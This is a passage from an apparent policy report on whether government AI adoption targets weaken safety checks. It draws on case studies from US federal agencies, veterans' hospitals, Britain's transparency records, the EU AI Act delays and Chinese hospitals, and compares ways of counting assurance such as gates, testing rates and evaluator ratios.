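The simplest explanation for the lack of numerical safety targets is that governments care less about safety than about growth. The uniformly high ratings for development in Africa are consistent with this, as is Canada's strategy, which gives safety C$50 million, or 2% of its new money. But budget shares are a crude guide to priorities, because testing a model costs much less than building a supercomputer. The amount itself is a better reason to criticize Canada, since it is well under half of the initial £100 million Britain used to set up one of the world's leading safety institutes.

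For poorer countries, the explanation may be limited resources more than attitudes. A government that can't provide reliable electricity or health care could reasonably give AI safety a lower priority. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this argument but raise two objections. First, some of the harms have already arrived. Altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. Second, large technology companies, which have an interest in adoption, help decide which issues get on governments' agendas.

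The first objection is stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. A country with few specialists gains little by repeating tests of a foreign company's model that Britain's institute has already done. But that institute is unlikely to check whether a Zambian ministry's chatbot gives correct answers in Bemba. If a poor country can afford only a little safety capacity, local testing of this kind is probably the best use of it.

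Japan is the clearest evidence that low priority does not always explain a missing target. Its first plan set a numerical target for safety staff but none for adoption, although the government was openly worried about falling behind in adoption.

### Is safety too hard to measure?

Governments might want safety targets but lack a good indicator, and safety outcomes are hard to measure. Suppose that AI systems in the imaginary country make 400 serious errors a year, and that citizens report 40 of them. The government then improves its testing and opens a complaints office. Errors fall by a quarter, to 300, but reported errors triple, to 120. A minister with a target for fewer reported incidents would have come closer to meeting it without the complaints office.

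Staff and completed work are much easier to measure. A safety institute can count its employees, and an audit office can count its audits. These counts are poor measures of quality, but so is the number of students that an AI course reaches, which Canada uses as a target. China set a 70% target for devices and agents without a published indicator. If governments leave safety capacity out of their targets because it is hard to measure, they seem to accept much vaguer numbers for adoption than the ones they reject for safety.

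### Are the commitments somewhere else?

A government may also have put its safety commitments in laws, budgets or separate plans. Faveri and Bhasin found national security in only 15 strategies and suggest that governments may cover it elsewhere. Canada, for example, covers military AI in its Defence Industrial Strategy. Their sample left out digital strategies and plans for single sectors, so it would have missed any safety commitments in those documents.

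This explanation is convincing for rules. Canada's strategy, for example, doesn't repeat the rule that federal departments must assess automated decision systems before deploying them. The State Council's wish to optimise security assessments implies that China already has them. Such rules don't need targets, because they require assessment of every system they cover. A promise to assess 60% of high-risk systems by 2034 would be weaker than an existing requirement to assess all of them.

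Only 14 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey required a risk assessment before deployment. Japan's 2025 AI law leads mainly to guidelines and government studies, and the government says its approach is to encourage companies to act voluntarily.

Laws also need staff to enforce them. If a country requires assessments but has three people to read them, departments will soon learn that nobody checks. Staff numbers could appear in a budget or an agency's annual report, as they do for Japan's institute, and a government can build up an institute without announcing a target. But a figure in an annual report only records how many people the institute has and doesn't commit anyone to hiring more.

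The three explanations account for different gaps. Existing laws can explain why a strategy sets no targets for compulsory checks, and problems with incident counts can explain why it sets none for outcomes. Neither explains why Canada set a figure for research chairs but not for evaluators. Low priority is one possible reason, and Japan's experience suggests another. Officials who don't expect to find enough evaluators at civil-service salaries have good reason to avoid promising a number, even if they want the staff.

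## What happened to safety checks where governments pushed adoption

A government that sets no target for evaluators may still check its AI systems carefully. Whether officials check less when pressed to use more AI is a separate question. Evidence that they do would include checks skipped or postponed after the pressure began, more of these lapses in bodies under pressure than in similar bodies without it, and officials' own records, such as minutes, memos or interviews with auditors, that give the need for speed as the reason.

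The comparison between bodies matters most because, like the comparison of English and Scottish hospitals, it would control for changes unrelated to the target, such as testers leaving every ministry for better-paid jobs.

No study has isolated the effect of an AI adoption target on safety checks, so the evidence comes from individual cases. A case is direct evidence if officials' accounts link weaker checks to the push for adoption. It is suggestive evidence if checks weakened after the push but something else could explain the change, and weak evidence if the timing doesn't fit or nobody recorded the checks.

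### The American rules for high-impact AI

The US government has no numerical target for its own use of AI, but it has pushed its agencies hard to adopt it. In April 2025 Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It instructed agencies to make adoption a priority and to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation".

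The same memo also sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, let people appeal and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met these requirements. After that, they had to stop using any system that did not meet them.

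An agency can avoid these checks in several ways. It can decide that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision, or call the system a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Vought gave this officer the job of championing the agency's AI goals as well as the power to certify pilots and grant waivers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests giving that job and those powers to different people.

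Vought's memo replaced a March 2024 memo from the Biden administration that required similar checks by 1 December 2024. The new deadline gave agencies 16 more months. The old rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, and the new ones cover a narrower group. If a caseworker reads a risk score along with the rest of an applicant's file, the score may well influence the decision without being its principal basis. The Federation of American Scientists thinks agencies' wider discretion under the new memo makes consistent implementation harder.

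Both changes coincided with the push for adoption, as we would expect if the claim were true. But they also coincided with the arrival of a new president who wanted faster adoption and less regulation in general, so we can't tell what the same administration would have done to the checks if it had cared less about adoption. The administration also did not abolish the checks, though it could have.

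### More systems, and fewer of them high-impact

Agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% increase because it uses a lower figure for 2024.

Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to such changes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 69% rise becomes about 50%. Reported use was also growing at least as fast before Vought's memo. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that uses at 11 agencies rose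 from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. So the inventories don't show that the memo sped up adoption, which makes it harder to blame the memo for what happened to the safety checks.

The share of uses subject to the stricter rules fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, although their number rose from 351 to 445. Part of the fall is due to NASA, whose new entries are nearly all research projects. Without those entries, the 2025 share is about 14%.

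Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those in the stricter category in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 left it, including nine that the Department of Justice uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency explained the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses moved into the stricter category. Most uses kept their status, and most of the changes reduced the checks required.

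Agencies also placed 110 uses in a new class for systems that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has decided are not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. The wording still matters for new systems. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably don't count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

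### What agencies did at the deadline

In the 2025 inventories, which most agencies published in January 2026, more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies still had over two months to comply, and a blank field doesn't prove that nobody did the test. As the deadline passed, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very different responses:

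| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 systems in use; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| State | Retired one pilot; listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| NASA | Had not finished monitoring plans or the independent review for its only high-impact use |
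| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for another system |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update by the time of the article |

The deadline made some agencies do more, at least on paper. The Department of Labor's response is what a safety check should produce. Relabelling is harder to judge, because an office assistant such as Copilot may never have belonged in the stricter category. Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it did not class the tool as high-impact. An agency that can relabel a system or call it a pilot has little need for a waiver, which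 it would have to justify to OMB within 30 days.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that ICE, the department's immigration enforcement agency, had moved a tool for analysing car licence plates back to pilot status, ten months after putting it into operation. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". The border agency downgraded a system for identifying travellers without giving a reason, and erased fields it had already completed. But DHS also moved an airport screening tool into the stricter category and retired a program that scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond.

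Officers at ICE, a DHS agency, use Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs of their faces. FedScoop reported that they were using it in immigration operations in early 2026 although ICE had not finished the impact assessment or monitoring plans.

### Old weaknesses and missing staff

DHS had problems with assurance before the 2025 push. In February 2025 its inspector general identified 20 areas where it needed to improve its governance of AI, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Lawfare reported that internal records released later suggest DHS largely missed the chance to test systems before deployment under the Biden rules too. In 2023, GAO found that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some of the gaps in 2026 therefore predate the 2025 push, and better reporting made them visible.

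Staff shortages are another plausible cause. In 2024, the government advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI, but between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026 it advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise. It also cut its workforce in early 2025, and recently hired specialists were among the easiest to dismiss. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found skills gaps at the tax service, which had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. DHS went through two government shutdowns in the months before the deadline.

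*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wants to use other safeguards instead, giving AI agents minimal privileges and monitoring them continuously. As AI use grows at the National Institutes of Health, the agency is building systems to apply policies and data rules to it now, because doing so later would be "like herding cats", an official from the agency said at the same event.

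The same administration cut staff and pushed for adoption within a few months. In the example of the ministry with 100 staff-months, this is like raising the target for launches while cutting the staff. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, describes the result after a year as progress on paper but gaps in practice (CDT, 2026). It lists fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressures as causes. The inventories don't show how much each cause contributed.

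### The chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The best evidence for the claim comes from an audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chatbots that the department gives its staff, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Auditors found that 79 of 135 prompts employees had shared with one another were clinical, including 56 for writing notes about patients and 17 for summarising their care.

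The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as high-impact, which required testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring. It did not class the chatbots as high-impact, so those requirements didn't apply, although many clinicians used the chatbots for much the same job. Both tools belonged to the same department under the same rules, so a general shortage of staff or a change of government can't fully explain the difference.

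When the auditors asked why, leaders said they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The auditors concluded that the emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation had influenced decisions about oversight. They also noted that that leader's view was consistent with Vought's memo, although the same memo required safeguards in proportion to risk.

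The leaders also skipped the checks because they thought of the chatbots as search engines. The auditors considered this a mistake because a chatbot writes new text instead of finding existing pages. An official who sincerely believed the comparison might have skipped the checks even without pressure to hurry.

Nobody knows whether patients were harmed. In a study that the auditors cite, 1.5% of AI output in clinical notes was invented, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The VA's system for reporting medical errors receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the auditors found no mention of AI in any of them. But the reporting form had no category for AI and the VA had no way to identify notes written with it, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

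After the auditors' first warning in January 2026, the department brought its patient safety centre into decisions about AI and began work on a category for AI errors. It promised rules by April 2027 for clinical use of the chatbots, including tests before deployment. Clinicians can presumably keep using the chatbots until then.

The evidence is direct for the VA's chatbots, because the people responsible told auditors that they had put access first. It is only suggestive for the rest of the federal government. Even the VA case concerns a general instruction to move fast rather than a numerical target, which might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

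### Britain's transparency records

Britain's government has also promoted AI in public services, most prominently in its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, but it has not set a share of services that must use AI. The best available measure of safety checking is the number of records published under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In each record, a public body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool. As the minister Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Public Sector*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for public bodies that deal directly with the public, and it covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with people.

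Departments were slow at first to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that 37% (about 32) had already deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. Yet only six records existed in spring 2024, judging by the numbers in Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard ATRS mandatory across government* (2025). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025 and criticised the slow progress.

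Publication then sped up. The total reached 59 in May 2025 and over 70 in July. By about April 2026 it was 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account published by the OECD. Transparency improved while the government was pushing adoption, the opposite of what the claim implies. The obvious explanation is that the government gave departments a deadline for this too. It promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March of that year, and it did.

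The promise was easier to keep because it excluded tools that departments adopted after March 2025 and the tools of their associated public bodies. There is no complete list of systems to compare with the 125 records. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, pointed to the transparency records. If a department adopts a tool and doesn't report it, the public can't see that a record is missing.

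A record also only describes a tool, so a department could publish a clear one for a system it had tested badly. It could also test a system thoroughly and publish nothing. The Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, says in *Working in the open* that its work includes an evaluation of how the records affect public trust, but public trust isn't evidence that the tools work.

Other oversight work has been delayed. The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that outdated computer systems, poor data and a shortage of digital skills were holding back AI in government, and made recommendations on these problems and on procurement. In May 2026 the science and technology department wrote to the committee that it would miss most of its deadlines for carrying out six of the recommendations. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*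 (2026), most dates moved from early 2026 to autumn or later, mainly because of resources and the need to coordinate across government. Several of the delayed measures would help adoption as much as safety, which suggests that ministers were not sacrificing checks for speed.

The British case is therefore weak evidence that pressure to adopt AI weakens safety checks. Officials blamed a lack of resources, nobody has compared departments under more pressure with those under less, and the only regular count of assurance documents went up.

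### The EU's postponed duties

The European Union changed the date when its checks take effect. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places strict duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help decide who gets public benefits. Providers must manage risks, test and document the systems, and design them so that people can oversee them. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

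On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026:

| | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

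The EU still aims for 75% of firms to use cloud services, big data or AI by 2030, but it has delayed the duties for hiring and benefits systems. Those duties will now apply for the last 37 months before the end of 2030, instead of the 53 months originally planned.

The delay also lets some systems avoid the duties even after it ends. The Act generally doesn't cover high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company therefore has a reason to launch a hiring tool before December 2027, because it can avoid duties that would have applied under the original timetable. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same.

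The Commission's main explanation for the delay is that technical standards were late, and it is a good explanation. The Act states duties in general terms, and standards turn them into specific tests that an engineer can run. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission itself missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk. If the duties had started on time, companies would have had to guess what counted as compliance, and cautious ones might have paid for the wrong tests.

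But the wait for standards explains only part of the delay. The Commission first proposed to start the duties soon after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties won't start until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, which is a reasonable argument for them, but they also guarantee a longer period without checks.

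In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, publicly asked for a two-year delay to the rules, which they argued threatened Europe's competitiveness in AI. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank whose report on competitiveness shaped the Commission's agenda, also called for a pause. The Commission presented its package as a way to cut costs and help companies innovate, so encouraging the use of AI was part of its case.

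The EU case therefore suggests that a government keen on AI will postpone checks. It is much weaker evidence about the 75% goal, which dates from 2022 and costs nobody their job if the EU misses it. Member states also all apply the same Act, so none kept the old timetable and could serve as a comparison. The EU did not relax every rule. Its bans on certain uses and its duties for developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect, and the May agreement added a ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

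### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals and local governments

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. Anyone could download it for free and run it on their own computers, which suited hospitals and public offices that didn't want to send confidential data elsewhere. Within weeks, local governments began announcing that they had installed it. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's models for work such as drafting documents and sorting residents' requests.

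About 300 hospitals had begun to use DeepSeek's models by the spring, some to support diagnosis. Tien Yin Wong, an eye specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and three co-authors asked in the medical journal *JAMA* that April whether this was "too fast, too soon". They warned that the models can produce convincing but false statements, and that doctors might rely on them too much. Running a model inside a hospital keeps data off other companies' servers, but it makes the hospital responsible for security, and many lack the specialists for that.

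These are warnings about what could go wrong. The paper includes no count of the hospitals that tested the models on past cases before letting doctors use them, and there is no earlier rate of testing for comparison. Some of the hospitals may have used the models only to answer questions about appointments, which needs much lighter checks.

The timing also rules out China's best-known adoption target as the cause, because the State Council didn't announce its 70% goal for devices and agents until August 2025, about six months after the rush began. The low price, eager software vendors and competition between hospitals could all explain the speed. Local leaders may also have wanted to be seen using a widely discussed Chinese success. Such political pressure resembles a target, but officials can satisfy it with an announcement, without using the system much.

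Regulators began to respond almost immediately. In February 2025 the health insurance authority in Hunan province reminded providers that AI must not generate prescriptions automatically, which national rules for online medicine had prohibited since 2022. In October the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and the National Development and Reform Commission issued guidelines for large AI models in government. They warned against "digital formalism", meaning technology that officials install for show, and told counties that they should generally reuse models from higher levels of government instead of building their own. That could improve checking, because a province is more likely than a county to have people who can test a model. But one undetected fault in a shared model could affect every county that uses it.

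In November, health authorities published a plan for AI in medicine that combined rules on supervision with a goal of near-universal AI assistance for diagnosis in primary care by 2030. Both the national goal and the rules came after the rush. Whether hospitals test more or less carefully under the plan will be better evidence about targets than anything from early 2025, which is weak evidence either way.

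### What a convincing study would need

The UAE's programme would be a better test than any of these four cases, because it has a numerical target, a deadline and consequences for officials. Researchers could compare federal ministries with Dubai's own departments, although the emirate's separate AI agent programme would make any difference harder to detect. The comparison would work only if both governments published how many systems they had tested, and when.

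Researchers could learn more from existing American data by following the same systems over time. They could check whether agencies under more pressure to adopt AI were more likely to relabel a system or move it back to pilot status just before the April deadline. Economists made similar use of the cluster of patients who left English emergency departments just before the four-hour limit. But not every agency gives its systems permanent identification numbers, so a system that changes its name can look like one retirement and one new launch.

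The researchers would also need an independent record of harm. The VA's new reporting category for AI errors could provide one once it starts, but nobody will be able to reconstruct how many errors the chatbots caused before then.

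## How a target could count assurance

Governments can change what they count before researchers settle how adoption targets affect safety checks. They have five main options. In each, a high-risk system means one whose errors could seriously harm people, such as one that decides who gets benefits.

| Design | What officials count | Who reports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | AI services that have passed specified checks | The ministry, with spot checks by auditors | Staff time for each check |
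| Paired target | The adoption rate, and the share of high-risk systems with an independent test | A statistics office for adoption, an audit office for testing | A register of high-risk systems, and the tests |
| Capacity ratio | Evaluators per hundred high-risk systems | The bodies that employ them | Salaries |
| Outcome target | Serious errors per million decisions | Reviewers who recheck a sample | Rechecking, for as long as the system runs |
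| Inspection | Nothing | Inspectors, and the ministry in its published reply | An inspectorate |

### A gate for the ministry with 100 staff-months

The imaginary ministry has 100 staff-months and needs 4 to launch a service and 6 to check it. When unchecked services count towards its target of 20, it launches 20 and can check only 3. If the government counts only checked services, that approach scores 3 out of 20, and the ministry does best by launching and checking 10. Reaching 20 would take 200 staff-months. The minister has to ask the treasury for another 100 or accept a lower target, so the cost of assurance shows in the budget.

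| | Staff-months | Launched | Checked | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Gate, same staff | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gate, twice the staff | 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gate only for the 5 high-risk services | 110 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Gate, but each check takes 1 staff-month | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Critics are often right that gates delay useful services. By the earlier calculation, the ministry does more good by rushing than by checking everything unless a serious fault costs more than about 2.9 million crowns. Requiring a gate for every service would therefore waste money on checking meeting summaries. Limiting gates to the five high-risk services would require only 10 more staff-months than the ministry already has.

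The last row of the table shows the easiest way to cheat. By cutting each check from 6 staff-months to 1, the ministry meets its target without any new staff. The count is the same whether the ministry has found better testing tools or reduced its checks to filling in a form. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of industry views, reports that auditors and internal teams sometimes put approval ahead of rigorous assessment.

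Auditors could deter sham checks by repeating a few checks in full. If half of the 20 checks were shams and auditors picked three services at random, they would have an 89% chance of picking at least one with a sham check. Repeating the three checks would take 18 staff-months, and the government could remove from the count every service that failed.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At €6,000 a staff-month, the imaginary ministry's check would cost €36,000, which is within that range.

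### What gates have achieved

A United Nations target for drinking water shows how much a target's result depends on the counting rule. Governments promised to halve the share of people without sustainable access to safe drinking water between 1990 and 2015. Few countries had national data on water quality, so the UN counted everyone who used an "improved" source, such as a piped supply or a protected well, whether or not the water was clean. In 2012, the UN announced that the world had met the target five years early, according to *Global assessment of exposure to faecal contamination through drinking water*.

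*Global Access to Safe Water* (Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram, 2012) used tests of improved sources in Ethiopia, Jordan, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Tajikistan to estimate contamination in other countries. This raised the estimated number of people with unsafe water in 2010 from 783 million to 1.8 billion, or 28% of the world's population. The share with safe water was therefore 10 percentage points short of the recalculated target. An extrapolation from five countries is rough, but even the low end of the estimated range adds 750 million people.

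Another 1.2 billion people used water that counted as clean but came from sources with several hazards, such as broken pipes or nearby latrines. A single test can miss later contamination. A check before launch can likewise miss later drift in an AI system, so passing it should count only until a set date.

The UN now uses a stricter definition, which also requires water to be free of faecal and priority chemical contamination, according to *Microbiological contamination of improved water sources, Mozambique*. By UNICEF's count in *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025), 2.1 billion people lack safely managed water. A government that adds an assurance requirement to an AI target should expect its headline figure to get worse too, and should publish the old series alongside the new one.

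Employers in New York City may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit, the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection told the city council (Mayuga, 2025). *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law, in force since July 2023, as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits measure only whether a tool disadvantages people by race or gender.

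Student investigators for that study looked at 391 employers. They found audit reports for 14 of the 267 with vacancies in the city, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because some employers may not use such tools. But Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) tried to collect every audit published by early November 2024 and found only 116, with great difficulty.

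The city also did little to enforce the rule. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Auditors also rang the city's complaint line 12 times about the law, and operators directed only three of the calls correctly.

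The European Union had a different problem. It wasn't ready to apply its checks on high-risk AI. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and member states' delay in setting up authorities and assessment procedures. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published one of the standards they were due to produce, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it has since updated.

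Assessors are scarce as well. Certain AI products need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess them. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, has warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" the law. Team-NB expects governments to begin authorising its members to assess AI in early 2027 at best. That leaves less than two years to authorise them and then assess every device that needs it before August 2028. Without enough assessors, an approval requirement either blocks useful products or, as in this case, takes effect late.

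### An adoption rate beside a testing rate

A government could instead keep its adoption target and add a second for the share of high-risk systems that outsiders have tested. It might report that 55% of agencies use AI and that outsiders have tested 40% of those agencies' high-risk systems. In the multitask model, adding an equal reward for checking would change officials' effort from 12 units on launching and 6 on checking to 10 on each.

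The government would have to require both the adoption level and the testing level, because if it averaged them, high adoption could make up for little testing. None of the four national plans compared earlier sets both requirements.

Officials could raise the testing rate by testing more systems or by shortening the list of high-risk ones. Suppose an agency has had 8 of its 20 high-risk systems tested, a rate of 40%. If it relabels 8 of the untested ones as ordinary, its rate rises to 67%. Some American agencies relabelled systems before their 2026 deadline, for whatever reason. An audit office should therefore keep the list, and agencies should have to ask the office to remove a system.

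They could also stretch the meaning of "independent". According to research reviewed in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), what companies call an AI audit often lacks outside oversight. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) describes a related criticism of the EU's system, in which private assessors have contracts with the companies they assess. Testers would have less reason to please the companies they test if an audit office chose them and paid them from a common fund.

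Even honest testers may measure different things. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds that existing audit frameworks differ in scope, metrics and methods. A testing rate of 80% would mean little if one agency's test took an afternoon and another's took six months, so the target needs a minimum standard for each kind of system.

Aviation has the nearest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, sets targets in the same plan for accidents and for governments' capacity to supervise airlines and airports. It aims for accident rates to fall by 2028 and for more countries to have enough money and qualified staff for oversight (ICAO, 2025). Each target has its own indicators, so a lack of inspectors shows up even in a country with few accidents. This matters because a country with little air traffic may go years without an accident even if nobody inspects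 its planes.

### Evaluators per hundred systems

A capacity ratio measures whether a country has enough people to do the checks. If a full check takes 6 staff-months, checking 100 high-risk systems takes 600 staff-months, or 50 people for a year. With 10 evaluators, each system gets a check every five years. A government can therefore choose the ratio by deciding how old a system's last check may be. At C$200,000 per evaluator, the figure used earlier for Canada, 10 evaluators cost C$2 million a year, or C$20,000 per system. Japan's abandoned pledge to double its safety institute's staff counted only people, so the target would have stayed the same however many systems the country introduced.

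Labour inspection has used such ratios for decades. *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006), a paper from the UN's International Labour Organization, gives benchmarks of one inspector per 10,000 workers in industrial market economies, 15,000 in industrialising ones, 20,000 in transition economies and 40,000 in less developed countries. Many countries had not reached their benchmark. In many places inspectors lacked training, transport and decent pay, and the good ones often left for private companies.

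The agency also warned that "no single measure is sufficient", and its own data show why. Inspectors averaged about 20 visits a year in Cuba and about 295 in Cyprus, according to DBnomics' *Labour inspection visits per inspector* (2024). Some visits take much longer than others, so Cypriot inspectors weren't necessarily doing better work, but every inspector would have counted the same in a headcount. A ministry could also improve its AI ratio simply by giving policy advisers the title of evaluator.

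In aviation, ICAO audits each country's capacity to oversee safety. Its auditors score whether the country has laws, money, trained staff and a way of getting safety problems fixed. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, after the country worked through the gaps that auditors had found. Oversight improved rapidly, but the scores don't measure how many accidents Nigeria prevented.

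The African average is much lower, at 62.2%. AFRAA's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation from the association of African airlines, breaks this down. Countries average 76.7% for basic aviation law and 37.7% for resolving safety problems. Passing a law costs less than employing inspectors, and an AI target that gave equal credit for both would probably produce the same pattern.

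Even ICAO's financial target is modest. ICAO wants at least 70% of countries to have enough money for oversight by 2028, and it chose 70% because that was already the global average. Such a target can stop countries from slipping back, but the world could meet it without improving.

Poorer countries have good reason to object to ratios designed for rich ones. The labour benchmarks set lower ratios for them, which is realistic but gives their workers less protection. Sharing staff is better where possible. Some countries pool aviation inspectors in regional organisations, and neighbours could pool AI evaluators too, leaving each country to test what depends on its own languages and laws.

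Money alone won't produce evaluators quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, warns that it may be hard to build a large enough pool of disinterested auditors in time. It proposes letting people without accreditation do limited parts of an audit, such as technical analysis, so that they can learn. It adds that auditors who fear being sued may turn down the riskiest systems, where their work is most valuable, so a capacity ratio could look good even if those systems went untested.

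*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader proposal, to measure how well a whole society could withstand harm from advanced AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. It sorts indicators into three groups: vulnerability (how much a country relies on digital services, for example), coping capacity (emergency services, medical stockpiles, how quickly organisations install security patches) and adaptive capacity (longer-term measures such as training specialists).

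A trial of the framework on Australia found gaps in medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. But the trial had no baseline for adequate resilience, much of its data was old or came from other rankings, and it didn't produce a total score. One suggested measure of cybersecurity expertise, the number of people in a country who use the code-sharing website GitHub, would count many hobbyists. The framework is more useful for finding weaknesses than for setting a target, and it doesn't cover whether a benefits agency has tested its software.

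### Errors per million decisions

An outcome target comes closest to what the public wants. ICAO counts accidents per million departures and averages them over five years so that one terrible year doesn't distort the trend. This works fairly well because airlines can hardly conceal a crash. It is harder to see when an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit. Often only the victim or the agency could report the mistake, but the victim may not know about it and the agency may not want to disclose it.

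Britain's railways show what can happen when people have to report their own failures. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, had set safety targets, ranked its contractors in league tables and written injury rates into contracts. Its reported accident rate fell, and directors credited better equipment and working practices. In 2010 the rail regulator noticed that staff were reporting about as many major injuries, such as broken bones, as less serious ones that kept people off work for more than three days. There should have been at least twice as many of the less serious ones.

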